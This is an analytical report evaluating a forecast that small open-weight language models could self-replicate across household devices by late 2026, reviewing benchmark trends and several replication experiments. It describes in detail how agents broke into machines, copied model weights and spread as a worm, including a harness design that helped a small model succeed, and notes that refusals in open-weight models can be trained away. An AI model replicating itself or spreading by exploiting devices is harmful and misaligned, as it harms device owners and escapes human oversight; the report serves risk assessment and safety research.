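A calculation like this requires scoring every model on the same scale. On a graph, GLM-5.2's score is a horizontal line, the scores of successive small models form a rising line, and the forecast date is where the two meet. Zhou and Freeman's summary gives the date but not the scale, the small models used or a margin of error, and neither Nolan nor 华尔街见闻 supplies these details. It is therefore unclear whether the small models' scores come from a public benchmark or from Anthropic's own replication tests.

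Anthropic seems more likely to have extended a trend in public benchmark scores than in the results of its own tests, though this is a guess. Public benchmarks have scores for dozens of small models going back to 2023, enough for a fairly clear trend, but using them means assuming that the scores predict replication. Anthropic's own tests measure replication directly, but if each older small model had only five trials and failed nearly all of them, there would hardly be a trend to extend.

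### The model that sets the level

Lambert reports that Z.ai gave subscribers to its coding service access to GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026. According to Digital Applied (2026), the company published the model's weights three days later under the MIT License, which lets anyone use and copy them.

The model has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. It is about 25 times the size of the largest "small" model in the forecast. At 4 bits, its weights need at least 372 GB of memory, as much as 93 of the TV boxes in Anthropic's forecast have in total.

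The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score, its Intelligence Index. In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51, ahead of every other open-weight model. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came next with 44. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had 60, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

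| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.1 | several benchmarks combined | 40 | 51 |
| GPQA Diamond | hard multiple-choice science questions | 86% | 89% |
| TerminalBench v2.1 | tasks on a computer's command line | 62% | 78% |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 62% | 71% |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 43% | 50% |
| HLE | expert questions from many fields | 28% | 40% |
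| tau3 banking | customer service with tools | 12% | 27% |
| CritPt | research-level physics | 5% | 21% |

GLM-5.1 was the same size as GLM-5.2, so the gains came from better training rather than more parameters. This mildly supports the forecast, which depends on small models improving without growing. The gains were very uneven, with GLM-5.2 improving by 3 points on science questions and by 16 on command-line tasks, which are much closer to what a replicator has to do.

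### A trend line from public figures

Public data is enough for a rough version of the extrapolation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, collected the scores and release dates of small models up to August 2025 for *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*. The GPQA Diamond benchmark is a convenient scale because GLM-5.2 also has a score on it.

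The best score by a small model was 36% in June 2024, from Google's Gemma 2 27B, and 71% in July 2025, from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507. (Epoch AI lists the Alibaba model at 31 billion parameters, just over Anthropic's limit, but the "30B" in its name stands for 30 billion.) That is a rise of 35 points in 13 months. At that pace, small models would have gained another 18 points and matched GLM-5.2's 89% in February 2026, four months before GLM-5.2 came out.

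A straight-line projection can't hold for long because it soon passes 100%. A common fix is to project the odds of a right answer instead of the percentage. A score of 36% means odds of 0.56 to 1, 71% means 2.4 to 1, and 89% means 8.1 to 1. The odds grew about 4.4-fold in those 13 months and had to grow another 3.3-fold to reach 89%, which at the same pace takes a little under 11 months. By this projection, small models reach 89% in mid-June 2026.

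The projected date also depends on the starting point. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 57.5% in December 2024, and a line in odds from there to the same Alibaba model reaches 89% only in early November 2026. A line fitted to all nine small models that set a new record between October 2023 and July 2025 reaches that score in May 2026.

All these dates fall before the end of the year, and most fall before October, when Zhou and Freeman found that small models still couldn't complete the network test. Perhaps small models fell behind the older trend after the summer of 2025. It seems more likely that answering science questions as well as GLM-5.2 is much easier than installing software as reliably, in which case GPQA Diamond is the wrong benchmark. The choice of benchmark and starting model moves the date by most of a year, so a forecast needs to give both.

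### How long small models take to catch up

Another way to check the date is to look at how long small models take to match large ones. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that can run on a single top gaming graphics card priced under $2,500 trailed the most capable models by 6 to 12 months. Most of the models it compared had 33 billion parameters or fewer, which is close to Anthropic's idea of a small model, though a gaming card is far more powerful than a TV box.

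Epoch AI's scores and dates also give the delay for particular models. LMArena, which appears in the table below, is a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

| Large model | Measure | First small model to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPQA Diamond | Phi-3 Medium (April 2024) | 10.3 months |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | LMArena | Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | 12.3 months |
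| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | GPQA Diamond | EXAONE-Deep-7.8B (March 2025) | 4.9 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | LMArena | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 (July 2025) | 9.2 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | Intelligence Index, an older version | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 (July 2025) | 7.8 months |

A far smaller model has therefore matched a large model's score before. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, nearly 130 times the size of Phi-3 Medium, whereas GLM-5.2 is only 25 times the size of a 30-billion-parameter model.

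These delays are all measured from frontier models, and GLM-5.2 was not one. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average. If small models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months and large open-weight models trail it by three, small models should match a large open-weight model 3 to 9 months after its release. For GLM-5.2, whose weights came out on 16 June 2026, that gives:

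| Delay after GLM-5.2's release | A small model matches it | If the delay is half as long again |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | mid-September 2026 | end of October 2026 |
| 6 months | mid-December 2026 | mid-March 2027 |
| 9 months | mid-March 2027 | end of July 2027 |

Anthropic's date implies a delay of six and a half months, close to the middle of the 3-to-9-month range. If every delay in that range were equally likely, a small model would have a 58% chance of matching GLM-5.2 by 31 December. If the delays were all 50% longer, the chance would fall to 22%. So the end of the year is a reasonable central estimate, but a fairly ordinary error in the delay would make a match by then unlikely.

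A different starting point gives nearly the same answer. yaroslavvb dates each level of the Intelligence Index from the first closed model to reach it, and for GLM-5.2's score of 51 that was GPT-5.4, 3.4 months earlier, in early March 2026. Adding 6 to 12 months gives early September 2026 to early March 2027. (Adding the full 6 to 12 months to GLM-5.2's own release date would count its distance from the frontier twice and make Anthropic's forecast look too early.)

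The delay has changed over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI cited an earlier estimate of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size. By 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best of them trailed closed models by four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes that as a slight widening since October 2025. These later figures include models as large as GLM-5.2. The 6-to-12-month estimate for small models was 14 months old when Anthropic published its forecast.

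Falling prices offer weaker support, because size matters more than price for a replicator, and a model can become cheaper to use without becoming smaller. Epoch AI wrote in its review of 2025 that if current trends held, any capability that existed then would soon be available very cheaply. But prices can fall because chips improve, or because a model activates fewer of its parameters for each token. GLM-5.2 cost Artificial Analysis only about $0.46 per task, but it needs memory for all 744 billion parameters.

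The date also depends on the choice of target. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, an essay from June 2026, has a graph with separate lines for the frontier, the best open-weight models and models that could run on an average laptop. Its 2029 date is for a far more capable class of model than GLM-5.2, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's date. But it does suggest that Anthropic's date is so soon largely because the target is an open-weight model that was already four months old.

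### Whether a general score predicts replication

These delays all concern general ability, so they support the forecast only if a small model that matches GLM-5.2 on ordinary benchmarks also matches it at copying software from device to device.

There is some evidence that small models can sometimes self-replicate as well as larger ones. In the earlier replication experiment that Live Science reported, the researchers planted security flaws on a chain of machines and asked models to break in and start a copy there. According to The Slop, a news site, GPT-5.4 and the small model Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in 33% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%.

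GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's general score, so in that experiment a small model was already as good at replication as a large model at GLM-5.2's general level. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a month before GPT-5.4, so by yaroslavvb's way of counting it must have scored below 51 on the index, yet it did more than twice as well as GPT-5.4 in the experiment. Some of the difference may come from the models' willingness to carry out an attack, or from how well the harness suited each of them, but predicting these results from the index would still have given the wrong order.

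The forecast could therefore be wrong in either direction. A small model whose developer had concentrated on command-line work could match GLM-5.2 at replication while still well behind it in general. Or a small model could match GLM-5.2's index score through science and mathematics but still fail halfway through an installation. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, assessed GLM-5.2's overall and cyber capabilities separately, which is sensible for the same reason.

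CAISI's report also covers item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. With enough results, Anthropic could put its replication tasks on the same scale as public benchmarks and see how closely performance on the two is related. Too few models currently have published replication results to do this well.

### Whether GLM-5.2 marks the threshold

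GLM-5.2 was the weakest model to complete the cycle in Anthropic's tests, but a weaker model might also be able to. The threshold lies somewhere between GLM-5.2 and the best model that failed, which the press accounts do not identify. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, and the next open-weight models below it scored 44. If Zhou and Freeman tested one of those models and it failed, the threshold is between 44 and 51. If they tested none of them, it could be lower.

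If the threshold is lower than GLM-5.2's overall index score, small models would reach it sooner. For example, a small model with a score of 46 might fill the emulated network as often as GLM-5.2 did, and so match its capability level in the forecast's sense. An extrapolation that used GLM-5.2's overall score as the target would then give too late a date.

Lambert's view of GLM-5.2 suggests that the gap may still be real. Lambert treated the model as a step change, despite a version number that suggested an incremental update, because modest benchmark gains can push an agent past a threshold where it becomes much more useful. Small errors adding up over many steps would produce this pattern. If so, a small model might need to nearly reach GLM-5.2's level before it finished the network test even once.

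GLM-5.2 also reasons at a length that a small device would struggle to match. It used about 43,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1 and 24,000 for MiniMax-M3. If its success at replication depends on this much reasoning, a small model may need a similar amount. That is little work for a server, but at the 0.39 tokens a second of Anthropic's 15 TV boxes, 43,000 tokens would take almost 31 hours. This makes "soon after" harder to believe for the worm.

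### Whether small models keep the same pace

The best score among small models stays flat for weeks or months and then jumps when a developer releases a better one, though the trend looks smooth over longer periods. The nine record-setting models in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond data came an average of 2.7 months apart. Zhou and Freeman published 2.6 months before the end of the year, so at that rate they could expect roughly one new record in time. The jumps ranged from 2 points to nearly 20. A forecast can therefore be right about the average pace and still miss its date by a few months because a developer released a good model in February instead of December.

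The average pace can change too, and the best recent evidence of that comes from frontier models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

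The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny reports that METR calculated that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. The main conclusion still seems fairly solid, because METR saw the redacted material, took no payment from Anthropic and was free to disclose that there were redactions.

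For the self-replication forecast, 1.4 is more useful than 1.9 because Anthropic doesn't make the small open-weight models it concerns. Suppose that on 12 October, at their historical rate of progress, small models were 80 days from being able to self-replicate. They would reach that point on 31 December. At 1.4 times that rate, they would reach it in 57 days, on 8 December, and at 1.9 times, on 23 November. If progress slowed by a third, they would reach it on 9 February 2027.

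It is uncertain whether any of this acceleration reaches small models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Developers of small models can also use AI assistants, though generally not the unreleased ones inside Anthropic, and they can train on the output of stronger models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That finding concerns one very well-funded company, and a laboratory with fewer chips might well meet a bottleneck sooner.

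The forecast may also count the acceleration twice. If Zhou and Freeman fitted their trend to small models from 2026, the "historical rate" already includes any speed-up since late 2025. If they used the whole period since 2023, the rate mostly leaves out that speed-up, and small models might be able to self-replicate sooner than the trend predicts.

### Whether benchmark gains carry over to long tasks

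Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer than the measured one. Its own data fit that warning, since the small models in the delay table took 10.3 and 4.9 months to catch up on science questions but 12.3 and 9.2 months in people's votes. Developers can try to please voters too, but an open-ended conversation is harder to prepare for than a known type of exam question.

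METR's results have a related limit. Lorica notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. Replication has features of both kinds of task. Its end result is easy to check, because the model either answers requests on the new device or doesn't, and developers can train models on goals like that. But getting there takes many steps and involves many unfamiliar errors, and small models failed at this stage in October.

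Better measurements may not arrive quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure. That makes trend lines less reliable, because the newest and most informative points are the least certain.

The longer delays measured by people's votes are probably a better guide to replication than the shorter delays measured by exam questions, although neither measure involves a task lasting many hours. Adding delays of 9.2 to 12.3 months to early March 2026, when GPT-5.4 first reached GLM-5.2's general level, gives a date between mid-December 2026 and mid-March 2027. Anthropic's date is near the early end of that range.

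## Do other experiments on AI self-replication support the forecast?

General benchmarks measure the ability to replicate only indirectly, but several research groups have tested it directly. Their results support the forecast's claim about skill fairly well. By May 2026, a model with 27 billion parameters, small by the forecast's definition, had copied itself through a chain of three servers after breaking into each one. The experiments give much less support to the later claim about worms on household devices, because none ran a language model on a cheap device.

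### Separate skills

Zhou and Freeman call the danger they have in mind "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The term covers a model's ability to acquire resources, make copies of itself and adapt to new problems in the outside world. The paper's researchers built four agents and gave them 12 tasks that drew on these abilities, but the agents completed only the easiest ones.

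The agents that the AI Security Institute tested on RepliBench in 2025 were much more capable. RepliBench has 86 tasks in 20 families. (The abstract on the Institute's website says 201, probably because a footnote mark ran into the number 20.) The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The scoring was lenient. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, so a model with only a 7% chance on each try would reach 50%.

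Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models could not get past financial companies' identity checks. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to steal weights protected by realistic security. Some low scores may not reflect a lack of ability, because some models refused a task after noticing that the environment was simulated.

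A worm built on a small open-weight model would avoid most of these obstacles. It would take over devices instead of renting them, so it wouldn't need to pass an identity check, and its weights would already be public. The remaining obstacle is getting a copy to run reliably on a new machine and keeping it there. RepliBench's reassuring result mainly concerns frontier models escaping from their developers, so it is less relevant to the kind of replicator in Anthropic's forecast.

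### Copying without a break-in

In 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process. Their paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported that 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves at least once in ten attempts. Each system consisted of an open-weight model and a simple harness. The researchers told each system to start a running copy of itself in a new container, a kind of lightweight virtual machine. An attempt succeeded if the model and harness were both running there at the end and answered a greeting.

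Earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and those in the 2023 paper, asked agents to install another model, such as GPT-J or Mistral-7B. Pan and colleagues thought this was the wrong test, because an ordinary model without a harness can't go on to replicate. They had each system copy its own weights and harness, though the copy only had to answer the greeting, not make another copy.

This was much easier than spreading across a network. The systems didn't have to find a target or break into one, because the researchers gave them a password for a service that provided the container. The container came with a powerful data-centre processor, and the files the systems had to copy included scripts for starting the model. The researchers left some necessary components off the installation list, so the systems had to notice what was missing, but they never had to deal with a device that didn't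 suit their software.

Small models did fairly well under these conditions. Qwen2.5-14B, which Alibaba released in September 2024, copied itself in three of its ten attempts, according to the paper's results section. The introduction gives a success rate of only 10% for a model of that size. Qwen2.5-32B, slightly over the forecast's size limit, succeeded 70% of the time, as often as a model nearly four times its size.

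The Fudan study also gives some evidence that general ability predicts replication. Only systems whose model scored above 39 on LiveBench, a general benchmark, succeeded. The correlation between that score and the success rate was 0.69, so the score explained about half of the variation in success rate between systems. That is enough to make a forecast from benchmark trends reasonable, but a particular model could easily gain the ability earlier or later than the trend predicts.

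### Breaking in as well

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could replicate when they had to break into another machine first. Each agent started on one machine, and another machine ran a web application with a single planted security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to obtain a login, copy a model and harness across, and get the copy answering requests. GPT-5.4 and the small model Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded a third of the time.

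Anthropic's rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The step-by-step results show where its models improved:

| Model | Runs | Logged in to the target | Got a working copy running | Working copies per login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% | 83% |
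| GPT-5 | 47 | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 66% | 19% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 84% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% | 57% |

Opus 4 already broke in every time, so the whole rise came from getting better at copying the model and running it. Zhou and Freeman regard this skill as critical for a replicator on unfamiliar devices. Most of the gain came in just the three months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

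The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The Qwen models copied their own weights, which makes their lower scores more relevant to the forecast.

Of the four Qwen models, only Qwen3.6-27B is within the forecast's limit of 30 billion parameters. It did better than the 122-billion-parameter model, although with fewer than 50 runs each, the gap could be chance. The two 35-billion-parameter models are slightly over the limit, but comparing them shows how much a new version can improve without getting bigger. The older one logged in to the target in 9 of 25 runs and the newer one in 26 of 31. Working copies rose from none to four, but this is weaker evidence. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large in the newer one's favour would still occur about 9% of the time.

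These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 11 of 59. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls to 15% and Qwen3.6-27B's to 27%. But refusals are a poor safeguard in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

In their most impressive experiment, Air and colleagues rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, put a different security flaw on each of the last three, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with one prompt. The model broke into the second machine, copied itself there and started the copy, which did the same to the third. A copy reached the fourth machine after 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. In Anthropic's October test, GLM-5.2 directed everything from a server, but in this experiment each copy ran on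 the machine it had just reached and took over the attack.

But this was only one chain. If each copy had a 33% chance of success, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time, so either the result was luck or this set-up was easier than the main tests. In 32 separate runs, each copy had to launch the next attack itself, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so in 2.

### How much the soft targets matter

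Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, told The Guardian that Palisade was testing in environments "like soft jelly in many cases". In remarks quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, O'Reilly valued the research but expected the outcome to look far less frightening in a real company with "even a medium level of monitoring".

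Air and colleagues concede that their targets had no firewall for the web application and no intrusion detection. An attacker who broke into the application could also read a login for the whole server, and real applications rarely expose one like this. The prompt named the target, so the agent didn't have to search for one. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors would probably be the main difficulty outside the laboratory.

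So the 81% doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 could break into a well-run company. The objection weakens the evidence for a trend much less, because even the earliest Anthropic models tested broke in almost every time, and later ones improved only at the steps after the break-in. Harder targets would lower all the success rates, but the ease of these targets doesn't explain why Opus 4.6 was so much better than Opus 4 at installing a model once it was inside.

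O'Reilly also objected that sending 100 GB across a company network for every new machine would be easy to notice, comparing it to walking through a china shop "swinging around a ball and chain". Live Science also quotes Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, who said that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly self-replicate because it needs too many resources. Both objections are good ones against large models, such as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose files came to about 119 GB. But the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up only 13.5 GB at 4 bits, and in most homes nobody monitors the network.

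Watkins was more worried about criminals using AI agents than about models escaping on their own. The experiment is not evidence against this view, since the researchers told the models to replicate. Air and colleagues also cite results from the AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication even as success in its tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

### A worm in a simulated company

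*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes the experiment closest to the forecast's worm. The researchers built a worm around an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics processor. They released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and IoT devices. Every machine had at least one weakness common in real companies, such as outdated software or a default password. The worm started on one machine and had no information about the others.

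The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. On average it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. (The paper's figure of 73.8% for the share of the network exploited seems to be a mistake, because 23.1 is 73.8% of the 31.3 weaknesses identified but 70% of the whole network.) The copying continued for 5.1 generations on average, and for seven in the longest chains.

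Only 44% of individual attempts to gain control of a machine succeeded, a much lower rate than these totals suggest. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as misplacing a quotation mark. The worm still spread because other copies could try the same machine later with a different approach, so it didn't need the near-perfect reliability that a single unbroken chain would require.

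#### What the harness supplied

Guan and colleagues used a modest model from 2025 without further training. They argue that small models often make good enough decisions but usually fail at this kind of work because they know fewer technical facts and lose track of long tasks. They therefore designed the harness to make up for these weaknesses.

The harness divided an attack into eight phases and gave the model only the information and tools for the current phase. Within each phase, it called the model separately to plan, check the plan against earlier failures, carry it out, summarise the result and judge progress. It stored useful discoveries, such as passwords, so the model could use them dozens of steps later. After several failures in a row, it made the model try another idea. It also looked up guidance on the weakness the model was trying to exploit and added it to the prompt.

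Outside knowledge helped in this study, but advice from Claude Opus 4.8 brought no gain in Anthropic's October tests. This may be because Anthropic's small model had to work out what to ask, while the harness in the Toronto-led study chose the information for the model. The Toronto-led approach worked even for weaknesses that researchers had disclosed after the model's training ended. On three machines with such weaknesses, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

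The harness did even more of the work at the copying stage. At first the model kept making errors when installing the worm's software on a new machine. The researchers then wrote tools that handled most of the packaging and installation, and with these the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled. The model only had to step in when a tool failed. The researchers had therefore already solved part of the problem that a replicator is supposed to solve by itself.

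#### Where the model ran

The main difference from Anthropic's scenario is that the IoT devices in this network did not run the model. When the worm captures a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it is supposed to install its own copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines then send queries to that machine and wait for instructions. An infected camera or printer can extend the worm's reach, but it needs a connection to a captured processor to use the model's reasoning.

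In the 15 main runs, even the captured processors were simulated. The researchers had only 30 graphics processors, so they kept them outside the test network and shared them among all the runs. Every copy of the worm sent its questions to this shared pool through the machines that had infected it. The runs therefore showed that the worm could spread when the researchers supplied the computing power for its reasoning, but they did not test whether it could take over that power itself.

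Guan and colleagues tested that ability separately, on machines with real graphics processors where the worm already had administrator access. The worm got the model running and launched a copy that used it in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). When the copy could use the shared pool instead, the worm succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts. Zhou and Freeman cite the study as showing that agents can copy model weights "across a GPU cluster". That description fits this smaller test better than the 15 runs.

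It is also unclear whether the model was small by the forecast's definition. The paper does not name the model and says only that it fits on a processor with 80 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, 80 GB could hold up to 160 billion parameters, more than five times the forecast's limit. If the model was near that size, the study is better evidence about good harnesses than about small models.

### Replication in Anthropic's safety policy

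While these results were improving, Anthropic gave replication less weight in its safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which abilities in a new model require stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the first version listed autonomous replication among the abilities that required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not in itself require those safeguards. Version 3.0, from 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

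OpenAI made a similar change. It once tracked self-replication as a risk that could delay a release, but the second version of its Preparedness Framework moved it to a research category that can't. In March 2025, Pan and colleagues still listed Anthropic among the companies that put self-replication at the highest level of risk. That was already out of date if Palisade's account of version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy is right.

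The timing looks awkward, since Anthropic dropped the threshold in the same year that Opus 4.6 reached 81% in Palisade's test. Anthropic may have dropped it because a stolen copy of Claude would be fairly easy to shut down, but this is a guess. Even with the threshold, the policy would offer little protection against the forecast's scenario, because it governs Anthropic's models and not other companies' small open-weight ones.

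### The remaining gap for small models

Each experiment left out a different part of the problem:

| Experiment | How the system got in | What ran on the new machine | Whether the copy carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | the researchers gave it access | the copied model, on a data-centre processor | not required |
| Air and colleagues | one planted flaw per machine | the copied model, on a data-centre processor | yes, in one chain of three copies |
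| Guan and colleagues (main runs) | planted weaknesses of many kinds | the worm's software, with the model elsewhere | yes, for about five generations |
| Zhou and Freeman (network test) | an unlocked port | Llama3.1-8B | only with GLM-5.2 directing from a server |

Palisade's chain, which a 27-billion-parameter model completed end to end in May, is compatible with Anthropic's finding in October that small models could not complete the network test, because Anthropic's test required much higher reliability. Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 57% of the runs in which it logged in to the target. GLM-5.2 did so on 34 of the 35 devices it had to reach, or 97%. At 57% per device, a model would fill all seven remaining places in Anthropic's network only 2% of the time, even if it always got in.

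Palisade's results also allow a rough estimate of how long that gap might take to close. The odds of success for Claude Opus rose about 70-fold in the nine months from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. A small model's odds must rise about 25-fold for its success rate to go from 57% to 97%. At the same pace, that would take almost seven months. Palisade published its results for Qwen3.6-27B in early May 2026, so small models would reach 97% in early December.

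This estimate is surprisingly close to Anthropic's date, but it deserves little confidence. It starts from only two successes by Opus 4 in 36 runs, and four successes would have moved it to mid-January 2027. It also assumes that small open-weight models improve as fast at this task as Anthropic's frontier models did, and that installing a model on a powerful server is about as hard as installing one on an emulated Android device. Android is probably harder, which would make the true date later.

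Anthropic's notes experiment and the installation tools in the Toronto-led study both suggest that a better harness could allow small models to self-replicate sooner. A small model that needed ready-made tools to equal GLM-5.2's results would arguably not have matched it, but a worm with those tools would be no less dangerous.

Much less evidence supports the claim that small replicators may follow "soon after". Qwen3.6-27B took about 54 minutes per copy on a processor with 80 GB of memory. A model of nearly the same size was estimated to take 71 to 150 hours to set up one copy on Anthropic's 15 TV boxes, roughly 80 to 170 times as long.

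## Would success in these tests carry over to real devices?

Success would probably carry over only partly. GLM-5.2 filled Anthropic's emulated network in four out of five trials, but Zhou and Freeman had removed several obstacles that a worm would face outside a laboratory. According to the Dispute Index, they call the result an upper bound on real-world success because the devices had an open port that required no login.

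That port is one of the more realistic parts of the test, despite critics' objections, because manufacturers have sold more than a million TV boxes that are just as open. The more important simplifications are that all eight devices were on one network and that the model directing the worm did not run on any of them.

### How the test differed from people's homes

| | Anthropic's network test | Real household devices |
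|---|---|---|
| Getting in | an open port with no login | most need a password or a software flaw, but some cheap ones need neither |
| The devices | eight emulators of Android 15 on cloud machines | many brands, with different chips, old software and little memory |
| Reaching the next device | all eight on one network | usually in another home, behind a router that blocks incoming connections |
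| The directing model | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | has to run on the infected devices if there is to be no server |
| The goal | the researchers told the agents to spread | somebody has to give that instruction, or a model has to start unprompted |
| The launch | the researchers' software started the agents | an attacker or an earlier copy has to do it |

The emulators probably made the set-up stage easier in a way the critics' published remarks do not mention. The worm had to install Llama3.1-8B on each device. At 4 bits per parameter, that model's weights take up 4 GB, which is all the memory in one of the TV boxes Anthropic bought and leaves none for Android. So either the emulated devices had more memory than a real box, or the worm used a more heavily compressed version of the model. On real boxes, a worm would normally have to split a model of that size across at least two devices,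 a step the network test did not include.

The emulators were also all alike, so a programmer who knew this could have filled the network with a conventional worm whose installation steps were worked out in advance. GLM-5.2 did something harder by working out the steps itself, but the test did not require the adaptability that is supposed to distinguish an AI worm from a conventional one.

### Kurtzer's objections

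Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ and founder of Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. His reasons, as Nolan reports them, were that Anthropic's own testing software launched the agents, the researchers explicitly told them to spread, and access to the target machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated". Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and told Anthropic to "stop confusing speculative scenarios with demonstrated capabilities".

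Kurtzer is right about the hacking. The agents connected to a service that accepted anyone, and Stanciuc likewise describes the hacking step as one that the researchers had made easy. The result therefore doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would do against a device with a password. (Jamieson O'Reilly made a similar complaint about Palisade's targets, though those at least had flaws for the agents to find.) But this objection applies only to devices with working access controls, and many of the devices in Zhou and Freeman's scenario don't have them.

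The point about agency seems weaker, because the forecast is about whether small models will be able to replicate. An experiment in which researchers told models to spread is no evidence that models will decide on their own to escape, but a criminal could give the same instruction in one sentence. Conventional worms have caused a great deal of damage without having any goals of their own.

Every worm needs somebody to start the first copy, so there is little to object to if Anthropic's launching software did only that. If it also started the agent on each newly infected device, the researchers had automated the last step of replication, and "self-replication" would be a less accurate label. That would hardly make a real worm less likely, because starting a program on a device that is already under control is about the easiest step to automate.

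Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher, and Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register, raised objections similar to Kurtzer's, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, instead called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Mollick's reading suits the end-of-2026 forecast better, because a forecast is about something nobody has demonstrated yet, and the missing demonstration does not count against it. Kurtzer's complaint applies to readers who take the network test as proof that the whole scenario already works.

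### The model that stayed on its server

The best argument against the word "self-replication" is that GLM-5.2 never copied itself. The worm installed Llama3.1-8B instead. *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a summary by the security company Red Code, describes Llama3.1-8B as the "inference workload".

The worm relied on GLM-5.2 to spread. Without that model's server, every copy of the worm would have stopped at once, because nothing on the infected devices could choose the next step. Llama3.1-8B, the model that the worm installed, answered test requests but took no part in the spreading, so the worm could have carried on without it. Any file that was equally large and equally difficult to install would have tested the same skill.

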